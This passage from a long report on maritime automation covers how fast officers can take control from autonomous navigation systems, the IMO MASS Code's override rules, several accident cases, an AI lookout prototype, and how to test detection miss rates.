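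In the head-on example, a master who needs 2.9 minutes to arrive and understand the situation, and another half minute to decide, must be called when the ships are at least 2.7 miles apart. An officer who notices the other ship at 3 miles has about 36 seconds to make that call. After that, it is still sensible to call the master, but the officer can't wait for the master before turning.

In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms and messages effective. An officer can explain what has happened and answer questions, whereas a master who has only the alarms must work out what happened from them. After a silent miss, even the alarms may be absent, so the master depends more on what the officer can explain in a few seconds.

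These results rely on masters' memories, and the sample is small. Masters may remember calls that ended well more easily than calls that came too late, or the reverse. The survey also covers only emergencies in which somebody had already noticed a problem and called for help.

### Quick action or a better understanding

Acting quickly can conflict with understanding the situation. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden transfer of control from an automated system to an officer on board. They hid the display behind a whiteboard until the scenario began, then asked students, officers and captains to avoid another vessel.

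The students and officers who avoided a collision responded relatively quickly. They judged that they didn't have enough time to understand the situation, so they first acted to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered information before acting. A short response time is not a simple measure of skill, because the person may have acted to gain time to think.

In such a trial, an owner should record when the officer first changes the ship's course or speed and when the officer can correctly describe the danger. An officer who acts after 20 seconds and understands the danger after 90 may be doing well, provided the first action is safe in nearly any traffic. Turning towards a second vessel increases the danger.

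Sometimes an officer should leave the automation in control. Brandsæter and Madsen had seven navigators supervise a simulated autonomous ship through eight traffic situations drawn from real data on a Norwegian ferry crossing (56 runs in total). The ship notified the navigator of a difficult situation and proposed a manoeuvre, which was occasionally wrong. The navigators succeeded in simple traffic, where they could easily see why the system had chosen its manoeuvre. In complex traffic, they were worse at intervening when, and only when, it was necessary, and their performance varied considerably.

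When the system asks an officer to take control, the officer has to assess both the traffic and the system's proposed manoeuvre. Checking the proposal may take longer than planning a manoeuvre from scratch. If the system has missed a boat, checking takes more work, because the proposal can look sensible for the vessels it did detect.

### Why the times differ so much

The Norwegian experiment gave shore operators 20 or 60 seconds, whereas the figures of more than 20 seconds for inland vessels and three minutes for masters are how long people needed. Treating all of these as response times would suggest, without evidence, that shore operators are about nine times as fast as masters.

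The time needed also depends on where the person starts. Wróbel and colleagues point out that earlier estimates of around 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room, whereas the masters in their survey had to come from elsewhere on the ship, perhaps from bed. The survey asked for a single time covering both the journey and understanding the situation, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a master already on the bridge could take control.

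The tasks also differ. A ferry doing 3 knots in a canal can stop within a short distance, and its operator has to deal with a few small boats. A master arriving on the bridge of a merchant ship may find a technical breakdown, a storm or a complicated encounter with several large ships. The master can need much longer to understand the situation, and the ship responds more slowly to the master's decision.

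Noticing a failure can take longer than any of these times. In the compass experiment from *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era*, even the fastest participant took more than six and a half minutes to notice the problem. A response time measured from an alarm can therefore badly underestimate how long an officer takes to respond to a failure that triggers no alarm.

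An owner should base the time budget on response times measured with the person who will respond, in the place where that person will be. Times from an attentive operator at a console do not justify leaving the bridge empty and calling an officer from a cabin. The slowest responses matter more than the average, because the average can fit within the available time even when half of the officers need longer.

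### What the MASS Code means by "ample time"

Under paragraph 8.7.4 of the MASS Code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. IMO does not specify the time in seconds, which is reasonable for a code that covers both machinery and navigation, but this means the owner has to work it out.

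Read literally, the provision covers not only handovers but also an officer who discovers that the system has missed a ship. No software can give that officer more notice, so the owner has to provide the time beforehand through the ship's speed, the frequency of searches and the distance between the officer and the controls. In paragraph 8.7.2, IMO goes further and expects people responsible for autonomous functions to be always "able and prepared" to take them over without risk to the outcome. Given the collisions in the Norwegian experiment, an owner would need strong evidence to claim that its staff meet this expectation.

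One way to make "ample" testable is to choose a success rate and measure how long it takes that share of officers to respond. Suppose 95% of officers can notice an alert, understand it and start a turn within 2.5 minutes. In the head-on example, the alert must then come when the ships are at least 2.25 miles apart. If the system can't reliably detect the other ship at that distance, the time isn't ample, even if an average officer would have responded in time.

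Planned transfers need time as well. Several masters may command a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. Paragraph 14.2.1.15 covers transfers of command to a remote operations centre, within one, or between two. The new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. IMO applies the same principle to remote operators taking over a watch.

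A planned transfer can wait until the new master understands the situation, but there isn't time for that in an emergency. An owner should therefore avoid scheduling transfers just before a busy strait or a port. A ship doing 15 knots travels 2.5 nautical miles during a ten-minute transfer.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Even a transfer of control between two stations a few steps apart can fail. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the approaches to the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

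According to the US Navy's 2017 report on the collision, the helmsman was having trouble steering while also controlling the ship's speed. The commanding officer ordered the crew to leave steering at the helm and move speed control to the neighbouring station. The crew unintentionally moved steering as well, so the helmsman's controls stopped working and the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

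The steering still worked, but the neighbouring station had control of it. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer returned it to the centre, and the destroyer began to turn left. The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, but the crew had not linked the controls for the two propeller shafts, and the sailor at the neighbouring station slowed only the left one. The right shaft kept driving the ship left for another 68 seconds, into the path of the tanker.

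The crew of *John S. McCain* regained steering from a third station at the stern about three minutes after reporting the loss, which was too late. The masters in the survey needed about as long to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. Even the people already on *John S. McCain*'s bridge didn't work out what was happening in time.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the crew was using the steering system in a backup mode that let someone at one station take control without the agreement of the person at the other.

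Paragraph 18.2.5 of the MASS Code addresses several of these problems for remotely operated ships. The stations should be able to synchronise all the information needed for a transfer. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre should clearly show which location has control. The ship should remain under control throughout the transfer.

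On *John S. McCain*, preventing two stations from steering at once would not have been enough, because the crew had trouble knowing which one was steering. A clear display would have helped only if someone had looked at it. A crew can check whether a station is steering by moving its controls slightly and seeing whether the rudder follows.

1. The person giving up control states exactly what is moving, such as "speed only, steering stays here".
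2. The new station shows the current rudder angle and engine settings, and its controls match them.
3. The person at the new station accepts, and the system then transfers the named function and nothing else.
4. Both people read aloud which station controls steering and which controls speed.
5. The new operator makes a small adjustment and confirms that the ship's equipment responds.

If the new station doesn't accept within a set time, control should stay with the current station. This five-step procedure is for planned transfers. An officer who needs to avoid a collision doesn't have time for it, so the emergency control has to work differently.

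### What a fallback manoeuvre can buy

When people can't respond quickly enough, the ship can sometimes gain time by acting first. Under the MASS Code, a ship that leaves its operating limits should enter a fallback state and notify the crew and any remote operators. The owner should define this state in advance, along with the procedure for entering and leaving it, and be able to test both. There may be several fallback states, since one that is safe in a harbour may be dangerous in a shipping lane. A fallback manoeuvre is a short movement the ship makes in this state while it waits for a person.

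In the head-on example, suppose the ships are 3 miles apart and nobody has responded yet. If one ship could immediately halve its speed, the time before it must turn would increase from 4 minutes to 5 minutes and 20 seconds. If it could stop instantly, the time would be 8 minutes. A real ship takes much longer to slow down, so the gain would be smaller, and the other ship would keep coming. A 30-degree turn at 3 miles would be more effective, because the ships would then pass about three-quarters of a mile apart, ignoring the time taken to turn.

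The turn is better only if the water to that side is clear. Stopping also has risks. In the Norwegian canal experiment, the ferry stopped correctly for the first boat, but this put it in the way of the second. A fallback manoeuvre must therefore be checked for its effects on all nearby traffic, although the check cannot include a boat that the system has missed.

### Semantic Lookout

Semantic Lookout, the prototype described by Christensen and colleagues, chooses a fallback manoeuvre using a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text. The prototype is meant to handle dangers that depend on what an object means as well as where it is. For example, a boat could easily steer around a small flag marking divers, but there may be people under the water nearby.

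The system works in the following steps.

1. A separate monitor detects that the scene is unusual and raises an alert.
2. The software takes one camera image and works out which parts of it show water.
3. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to its edge in the image.
4. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths and draws them on the image. Option 0 is to hold position.
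5. The model chooses one number and briefly describes the danger and a suitable response.
6. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the alert clears or the operator takes control with a joystick.

If the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. The model can't invent a route or change the voyage plan, which limits the harm from a strange answer.

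The researchers tested path selection on 40 harbour scenes: ten with a diver flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a sign such as "keep out". They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene, and the researchers compared these ratings with the paths chosen by the models and by some simple rules.

| Method | Choice was acceptable | Choice was among the best |
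|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

GPT-5, the best model, chose an acceptable path in 68% of the scenes, more often than the simple rules did. With only 40 scenes, though, the uncertainty ranges overlap (52% to 80% for GPT-5 and 31% to 60% for holding position). GPT-5 still chose an unacceptable path in about a third of the scenes, so the operator can't treat the manoeuvre as a solution.

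Describing the danger was easier than choosing a path. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took about 6 seconds, while GPT-5 on its highest setting scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. In the head-on example, waiting 59 seconds would use up half a mile, and the small improvement would hardly be worth the delay. GPT-5 took about 16 seconds, or an eighth of a mile, to choose the paths in the table above.

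In the ten fire scenes, a simulation moved the boat along the chosen path. After a minute, the boat was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, whereas a boat that kept its course was 4.3 metres closer. Results for the chosen path ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. At 1 knot a boat can travel only about 31 metres in a minute, so the manoeuvre added a modest distance and, in some scenes, none.

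The researchers then ran the full sequence five times on a real research ferry with a diver flag in the water. The model took about 30 seconds to choose, and the operator ashore took control and brought the ferry safely to the dock. These runs showed that the parts could work together on the water, but they did not test whether the system would notice the flag, because a person raised the alert by hand.

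Operators in the field runs disliked dividing their attention between the map and the camera picture. They wanted the danger marked on the picture, with its distance and bearing, and a constant display of who had control. They also preferred short text and wanted to know when the system had last detected the object. These requests came from only five sessions, but they fit the masters' complaint that bridge alarms often do little to explain a situation.

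The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the same design could probably score higher and respond faster now. A better model would not remove the other limits. The camera faces only forwards, the system chooses once without revising its plan, and the researchers did not test it at night, in rain or against glare. A large ship already travelling at 15 knots also can't start from rest and move at 1 knot.

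The models' mistakes were concentrated in scenes with small, inconspicuous objects. Nearly 64% of the answers about diver flags and 30% of those about people in the water fell in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with just over 1% for fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or clutter. An AI lookout is likely to miss the same kinds of target, so the fallback may work worst in the scenes where alerts are least reliable.

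After a silent miss, nothing prompts the system to start a fallback manoeuvre. An owner could let the officer start one with a button, which would give an officer who notices a boat late some time to think. But the system would choose a path without having detected the boat, and might steer towards it. The officer should therefore choose the direction, or at least point out the danger to the system before the manoeuvre starts.

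## Designing the override

On ships with autonomous or remote navigation, IMO expects people to be able to override the system from any location where navigation can be controlled. Under paragraph 16.5 of the MASS Code, the means of override should be simple to operate, take effect immediately and be "independent of the systems that they control".

The paragraph applies to systems that can navigate or steer the ship. An officer overrides an advisory AI lookout by disagreeing with it, but may have to take over from the autopilot within seconds. The Code's three conditions are also a useful test for that takeover.

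### Simple, independent and immediate

A simple override takes one action that the officer can perform in the dark on a rolling ship, such as pressing a large button beside the wheel. A touchscreen menu is too hard to use in those conditions. The software should accept the command in every mode, without a password or an "Are you sure?" message. The button should only switch the autopilot off, because if it also switched the autopilot on, an officer who pressed it twice under stress would give control back.

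An independent override is one that a fault in the navigation system can't block. An icon on that system's screen is useless if the computer freezes. A switch that physically cuts the computer's connection to the steering gear will still work if it has its own wiring and power supply. An engineer can test this in port by shutting down the navigation computer, then its power supply, and checking each time that the wheel still moves the rudder.

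A ship could pass that test and still leave the officer dependent on the faulty system for information. If the gyrocompass has drifted, an officer who takes the wheel and follows the main display will steer the wrong heading by hand. The officer also needs a magnetic compass and a rudder indicator that don't get their data from the navigation system.

The Code gives no time limit for "immediately". Under IMO's older standard for ordinary autopilots, changing to manual steering should take no more than two controls and three seconds, whatever the position of the rudder. A ship doing 15 knots travels about 23 metres in that time. A remote operator's command also has to cross a radio or satellite link, and the operator can't override anything if the link fails. A ship with nobody on board therefore needs a fallback state that starts without a command from shore.

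An immediate transfer of control to the officer can cause a sudden turn. If the autopilot is holding the rudder 10 degrees to starboard and the wheel is centred, the rudder will swing to the centre as soon as the officer takes over. Manual control should start from the rudder's current angle.

Paragraph 10.7, on controllability, covers more than the switch. IMO wants software to give operators accurate and timely information, let them check at any time what the system is doing, and confirm their commands. Operators should be able to take over, adjust or override the system quickly enough to minimise risk. Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode and have the means to intervene. A master ashore who has an override button but no view of the ship's situation does not really have those means.

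The next two accidents involved a naval vessel and a cruise ship. The Code would not have covered either ship, and both had a working way to switch to manual steering.

### The autopilot on HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand Navy's survey ship *Manawanui* was mapping the seabed near a reef off Upolu, Samoa. It steered with azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in different directions. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the ship was heading towards land at about 6 knots, roughly half a mile from the reef. The officer in charge tried to turn to starboard, but the autopilot was on and held the heading.

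| Time | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:13:08 | Autopilot on | The ship holds 340° |
| 18:14:47 | Thrusters to starboard | The thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:53 | Thrusters to 90°, about 75% power | The ship still holds 340° |
| 18:16:43 | Thrusters astern, 80% power | The thrusters don't match the ordered angle |
| 18:17:00 | Full power astern | The thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:59 | | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
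| 18:27:40 | Autopilot off | The crew regains full control |

The orders for more power evidently took effect but the orders for direction did not, so the officer's call for full power astern drove the ship faster towards the reef. The ship struck with about three times the kinetic energy it would have had at 6 knots. This looked like a thruster failure to the people on the bridge, but the Court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering fault.

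The ship's checklist for a thruster control failure began with switching from autopilot to manual. That step would have restored control even though the diagnosis was wrong, but nobody took it in the 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first failed turn and the first contact with the reef. The captain arrived on the bridge 39 seconds before the impact.

Soon after the impact, the officer shut the engines down. This gave the crew a second reason why the thrusters might not respond, which can only have made it harder to identify the autopilot as the cause. They tried backup controls without success. Nearly ten minutes after the impact, the voyage recorder picked up someone asking about taking the ship out of "auto". All 75 people on board got off, and the ship sank the next day.

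Lack of preparation contributed. The captain and the officer supervising the survey did not have the navy's endorsement for that ship. The officer in charge had it but had not completed the training it required. The crew had planned drills for engineering failures that morning but skipped them because the ship was so close to the reef.

An indicator light for the autopilot helps only if someone looks at it, and these officers were looking at the thruster controls and the reef. The console could instead warn the crew when the ship's response does not match an order. If a thruster has not followed its lever for five seconds, a spoken message could announce "Autopilot has control" and a light could mark the button that switches it off. On *Manawanui*, the message would have come about three minutes before the impact. It would need to sound different from the other alarms, since the electronic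 chart's alarm began at 18:15:20 and nobody on the recording mentioned it.

Another option is to let the officer take control by moving the lever, as a driver cancels cruise control by braking. This would have worked at 18:14:47, without anyone having to remember the mode. But someone could also switch the autopilot off by accident. Before an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in Florida in 1972, its crew apparently disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold by bumping the controls, and they did not notice the descent. A ship's lever should therefore need a firm, deliberate movement, and the console should announce every mode change aloud.

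### The manual steering on Crown Princess

On 18 July 2006, an officer on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* switched to manual steering, and the ship heeled about 24 degrees. Of the 4,545 people on board, 298 were injured, 14 of them seriously.

NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) describes a ship travelling at about 20 knots in shallow water off Florida, with its heading swinging from side to side under automatic steering. The captain and the second in command left the bridge while the heading was still unsteady. About two minutes later, the second officer saw the ship turning to port at nearly 20 degrees a minute and took the wheel.

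The officer meant to turn to starboard but turned the wheel 10 degrees to port. Six more wheel orders followed in the next 39 seconds, alternating between the two sides and reaching 45 degrees to port. A colleague called out the rudder's position, but by then the officer was giving orders faster than the ship could respond. The rudders moved at about 3 degrees a second, so going from 30 degrees starboard to 35 degrees port would have taken about 22 seconds. The officer gave those two orders 4 seconds apart. The rate of turn reached 80 degrees a minute, four times the rate that had first alarmed the officer.

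The switch to manual steering was immediate, but two other features of the controls made it more dangerous. Switching off the automatic system removed its 10-degree limit on the rudder. The officer also pulled back the throttle, but the ship did not slow at once because the captain had transferred engine control to the engine room.

The wheel could become stiffer beyond the angle that is safe at the ship's current speed, so that an officer can still turn it further, but only deliberately. A permanent limit would be a poor solution, because an officer may need full rudder to avoid a collision. Showing the ordered and actual rudder angles side by side would also help an officer see that the ship has not yet had time to respond. The existing display may have added to the alarm because it showed every turn to port in red, the usual colour for port on ships. The officer recalled that the bright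 red immediately drew the eye.

The officer had a real problem. A study for the manufacturer found that the autopilot could not cope with the way a large ship handles at high speed in shallow water. The manufacturer later added two optional alarms. The second sounds when the depth in metres is less than $0.065v^2$, where $v$ is the speed in knots. At 20 knots, that is 26 metres. *Crown Princess* had only about 16.5 metres of water, so the ship would have had to slow below about 16 knots to avoid the alarm. Reducing speed would have been a safer first response than a large rudder order, if the bridge had still had control of the engines.

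The NTSB named the second officer's wheel orders as the probable cause, and the senior officers' handling of the system and inadequate training as contributing causes. The second officer had taken a three-day course on the system two years earlier, but had hardly used it before joining the ship 11 days before the accident. Princess Cruises later introduced checklists for switching automatic steering on and off, and planned simulator training for emergencies.

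A good rule for an officer in doubt is to switch to manual, give a small order, check that the ship's equipment follows, and then make the turn that the situation needs. Switching to manual would have been good advice on *Manawanui*, but the officer on *Crown Princess* did switch and then turned the wheel the wrong way. The check takes a few seconds. It would have shown the *Manawanui* crew that they had regained control and given the *Crown Princess* officer a chance to notice the mistake. Officers need to practise this at full sea speed, when a small rudder angle has a large effect.

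### Protocols for three kinds of override

On a ship with an AI alert system, "override" can mean rejecting an alert, acting when there was no alert, or taking the helm from an automatic system. Protocols should require more evidence for rejecting an alert than for the other two, because an officer who wrongly rejects an alert loses a warning about a real danger, while one who wrongly acts without an alert usually loses only a little time. The sample protocol below is for a ship with a crew on board.

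| | Rejecting an alert | Acting without an alert | Taking the helm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Officer of the watch or master | Officer of the watch or master; anyone on the bridge may report a danger | Officer of the watch or master |
| Evidence | An explanation of the alert from a second, independent source | One credible sign, such as a light that the lookout reports | Any doubt about what the ship is doing or is about to do |
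| Whom to call | The master, if nobody can explain the alert within two minutes | The lookout at once, and the master as soon as time allows | A helmsman and the master, plus the engine room if it controls the speed |
| What the bridge shows | The alert stays on the screen, silent, with the time and reason | The contact appears on the screen, marked "entered by crew" | "Manual" appears beside the wheel, and the officer says it aloud |
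| Return to automation | The alert sounds again if the danger increases | The officer removes the contact once it is safely past | The officer re-engages the autopilot on a safe, steady heading, after checking its settings |

Suppose the system alerts the officer to a wooden fishing boat 34 degrees to starboard, and the officer looks along that bearing and sees only haze. This is not enough to reject the alert, because haze would also hide a real boat. Finding a buoy at that position on the chart and on the radar would be enough. If the officer still has no explanation for the alert after two minutes, the ship should slow down or turn as if the boat were there.

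Rejecting one alert should not change how the system treats the next one. Changing the alert threshold is a separate decision, limited to the owner's tested settings.

When the officer turns the ship without an alert, the automation may work against the turn. An autopilot that follows a planned track will treat a small change of heading as an error and steer back. The officer should therefore switch to manual or enter a new course, and check that the ship keeps turning. Meanwhile, the system should log the contact the crew entered and keep scanning for other vessels.

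The senior person on the bridge may already be in control when a junior officer has doubts. The second officer of *Crown Princess* said that the captain had declined the officer's suggestion to use hand steering, but investigators could not confirm this from the recording. A protocol could require the captain to answer such a suggestion with a reason that both people can check, such as "No, the swing is getting smaller".

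Switching automation back on is risky too. The NTSB reviewed a 1994 incident in which a cruise ship's officer changed from one automatic steering mode to another while the ship was 24 degrees off the heading for its planned track, not knowing that the difference had to be within 5 degrees. The ship turned sharply, and 13 people suffered minor injuries. In 1999, another cruise ship turned sharply when a watchkeeper re-engaged automatic steering with the rudder limit set far too high, a setting the system should not have accepted.

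Before re-engaging the autopilot, the officer should read aloud the current heading, the heading the system will steer and the rudder limit, and a second person should confirm them. The officer should then stay at the wheel until the ship has held its course for several minutes. If the crew took over because they suspected a fault, the autopilot should stay off until they have found the cause or the master has accepted the risk.

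### Should the AI be able to lower the level of concern?

The lookout might report a danger when the AI finds nothing, or the AI might give an alert and then withdraw it. One way to settle such conflicts is to let any one source, whether a person, the radar or the AI, raise the level of concern, but not to let the AI lower it alone.

The main argument for the rule is that silence from the AI is weak evidence when conditions are poor. Suppose half of the faint shapes that a lookout reports turn out to be dangerous contacts. In the earlier example, the system misses 32% of dangerous contacts in fog or darkness and gives no alert for 98% of harmless ones. If it gives no alert for the lookout's shape, the chance that the shape is dangerous is still

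$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.32}{0.5 \times 0.32 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 25\%$$

An officer who stopped investigating because the AI found nothing would be ignoring a one-in-four chance of danger. The true chance is probably higher, since a shape that is faint to the lookout is likely to be hard for the camera to detect too.

In clear daylight, the system misses only 2% of dangerous contacts, and the same calculation gives a chance of 2%. A rule that ignores the AI's silence in these conditions wastes good evidence. A person may also be less reliable than the system. For example, a tired lookout might mistake a patch of moonlight for a boat when a thermal camera correctly detects nothing.

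Another objection is workload. If every source can raise concern but only people can lower it, unresolved warnings may pile up. The forty false alarms a month in the earlier example would be manageable in clear weather, but in fog several may stay open at once. In an engine room with a hundred alarms an hour, the rule would be unworkable unless the owner limited it to a few serious dangers.

The rule could also encourage unnecessary manoeuvres. On *Crown Princess*, the officer's reaction to one indicator did more harm than the original swing. When a report raises concern, the officer should therefore look and prepare before turning. The rule could require the officer to search along the bearing after a single report. If the officer can't explain the report within two minutes, the next step could be to call the master and put a helmsman at the wheel. The officer can still turn at once if time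 is short.

On balance, the rule is worth adopting for collisions, fire and people overboard, with two exceptions. The system should be able to close an alert by itself when the radar confirms that the contact has passed and is moving away. It should also be able to lower an alert when a different type of sensor that works well in the current conditions indicates a harmless cause. Losing sight of the contact on camera should not be enough. On *Viking Sky*, for example, the low-oil alarms cleared within seconds even though the oil really was low.

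The rule does nothing about officers who lower the level of concern too readily, as the second officer of *Royal Majesty* did with the lookouts' reports. The requirement for an independent explanation should apply to people's reports as well as the AI's alerts.

### Real oversight or someone to blame

An override alone does not guarantee that a person is in control. In paragraph 8.7.1, IMO expects crews and remote operators to be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions and intervene if required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a more general standard. Under it, the system must respond to the reasons and facts that matter to the people responsible for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for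 its effects.

The simulator studies by van de Merwe, Veitch and their colleagues, described earlier, suggest that for meaningful oversight on a ship, the officer needs enough information to judge the system, enough time to act on that judgement, and a control that works.

Critics of human oversight say that an owner can install the control, neglect the rest and then blame the officer. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

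In the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *AI, Automation and the Human Premium*, Steven Jones, founder of the Seafarers Happiness Index, argues that accountability must rest with whoever "had the power to override the machine", a view that worries some critics. This is reasonable if the officer could actually have overridden the system, but unfair if the officer had 20 seconds to act, no alert and no training on the controls.

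The aftermath of the *Manawanui* sinking gives the objection some support. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors besides the direct causes, including training, supervision and risk management. The Court also found no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for surveying. The Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui* reports that three officers face a court martial on charges of negligence. The most serious charge carries up to two years in prison.

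But the charges involve more than a forgotten switch. The captain is also accused of failing to assess the risks of surveying near reefs, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*. The captain had much more control over that decision. The captain denies the charges. A court martial judges individuals, so it can't correct weaknesses in how the navy trained its crews. Bill Hodge, a retired law professor quoted in Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking*, believes the case has no precedent in New Zealand.

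The objection is a reason to make overrides effective rather than remove them, because without one, a crew that did recognise the problem could do nothing about it. An owner can check whether the override works in practice by running trials with the ship's own officers and controls. If only 12 of 20 officers notice the problem and regain control in time, the owner can't present the override as a reliable safeguard, and should share the blame when it fails.

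The MASS Code allows for shared responsibility. Under paragraph 10.5, those who develop, deploy or operate the software should have ways to ensure accountability for it. IMO does not say how to divide blame between them and the master after an accident. Owners can settle part of this in their contracts with manufacturers, for example by requiring records of known misses and of every software change.

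### The master's authority and honest mistakes

The International Safety Management Code gives the master overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution. SOLAS forbids owners and charterers to prevent the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary for safety at sea. IMO asks companies in its MASS Code to maintain this authority on ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. A company should not require the master to get permission from an office ashore before switching off an automatic system.

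The officer of the watch should be able to override the AI alert system and the autopilot without waiting for the master. The STCW Code already requires the officer to use the helm and engines without hesitation when necessary. The master's standing orders should give the same instruction for both systems, because a junior officer may otherwise assume that only the master can overrule expensive equipment.

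The MASS Code's provisions on override do not protect an officer who overrides the system wrongly but in good faith, so following the system may be safer for an officer's career. If the ship hits a boat that the AI missed, the officer can point to the empty screen, but an officer who turns to avoid a boat that was not there is solely responsible for the recorded delay.

A needless turn usually delays a ship only slightly. If a ship doing 15 knots turns 30 degrees, holds the new course for ten minutes and then takes another ten to return to its track, it loses less than three minutes. A manager who reprimands an officer for this may discourage them from making the next turn, which could be necessary.

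European aviation law offers a model, known as "just culture". It protects staff from punishment for actions and decisions that fit their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. A shipping company could adopt a similar policy for overrides:

- The company judges the decision by what the officer could have known at the time, whatever the outcome.
- An officer who had a credible reason to override and reports it promptly faces no disciplinary action, even if the reason turns out to be wrong.
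- The same protection covers an officer who followed the system after making the required checks.
- It does not cover someone who disabled a safety device, was drunk on watch or knowingly ignored a danger.

This policy would probably protect the second officer of *Crown Princess*, who responded to a real and alarming swing and whose poor steering was largely a training problem. It would not protect the master of *Solong*, who sailed with the watch alarm off. The *Manawanui* case is harder to judge because the crew made an honest mistake but also skipped the first step of a written procedure.

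The ship's data should help tell these cases apart. Under the MASS Code, the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. For each override, they should show what was on the screen, which mode was active, what the officer ordered and how the ship responded. The officer should be able to see this record before giving an account, because memories of frightening events are often wrong.

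A company's promise doesn't bind a flag state or a prosecutor, who can still bring charges after a serious accident. The company can at least put the policy in the officer's contract and pay for independent legal advice.

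## Testing the system with its crew and counting misses in service

Officers who expect fair treatment after a mistake are more likely to report boats that the AI alert system missed. The owner needs those reports because a low miss rate is hard to prove before installation, and the system keeps no record of what it failed to detect.

### How many contacts it takes to prove a low miss rate

If a system misses a share $p$ of dangerous contacts, the chance that it detects all of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

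$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 dangerous contacts without a miss, an owner can be 95% confident that the system misses less than 1% of them. The ship in the earlier example meets four dangerous contacts a month. If 5% of them occur in fog, it meets one in fog every five months.

| Claim | Contacts needed, with no misses | Ship-months |
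|---|---|---|
| Misses less than 5% | 60 | 15 |
| Misses less than 1.9% | 160 | 40 |
| Misses less than 1% | 300 | 75 |
| Misses less than 1% in fog | 300 in fog | 1,500 |

Collecting the fog data would take one ship 125 years, or a fleet of 100 ships 15 months. The 1.9% in the second row comes from the earlier example, where a system with a miss rate below 1.9% helped even if the officer stopped looking.

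Good systems will often fail a test that allows no misses. A system that misses 0.5% of contacts has only a 22% chance of detecting 300 in a row. After one miss, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 contacts. The owner and manufacturer should agree on the sample size and the permitted misses in advance, for instance no more than four in 1,000, because a manufacturer who can keep testing until the result looks good is more likely to pass by luck.

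The contacts also have to be independent. A ferry that crosses the ship's route every day provides 30 encounters a month, but if the software recognises it once, it will probably recognise it every time. Someone also has to know about every contact, whether or not the system detected it. A log of 300 alerts with no recorded misses proves very little, because there may have been misses that nobody noticed.

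### What simulation and staged targets can replace

Simulation works well for testing everything that happens after detection. Engineers can run thousands of traffic situations overnight to check whether the system correctly calculates how close another vessel will pass and escalates an unanswered alert in time. They can also delay each detection by two minutes and count the encounters in which the ship can no longer avoid a collision.

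Simulator testing gives much weaker evidence about detection itself, which some simulators leave out. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), four experienced mariners gave feedback on how a collision avoidance system explained its choices. The researchers assumed that the system had the exact position of every vessel. This was reasonable for an early study of explanations, but such a system can't miss a vessel, so the study couldn't test how mariners cope with a miss.

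Other simulators generate camera pictures for the software to interpret. The result then depends on how realistic the simulated fog and wet wood are. Engineers can test that realism by rebuilding 50 recorded encounters in the simulator and checking whether the software misses the same boats there as in the recordings.

A staged target is a real boat that carries a position recorder and approaches the ship on planned courses. It can replace years of waiting for rare conditions. If each approach takes 20 minutes and fog lasts six hours a day, a team can complete 18 approaches a day and 300 in 17 foggy days. But 300 approaches by one boat mainly test detection of that boat, so the team should use boats of as many sizes, materials and colours as it can. Staging is also unsafe in a storm, and fog is dangerous for the test boat's crew. A remotely controlled target would be better in those conditions.

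### Why the software's accuracy is the wrong test

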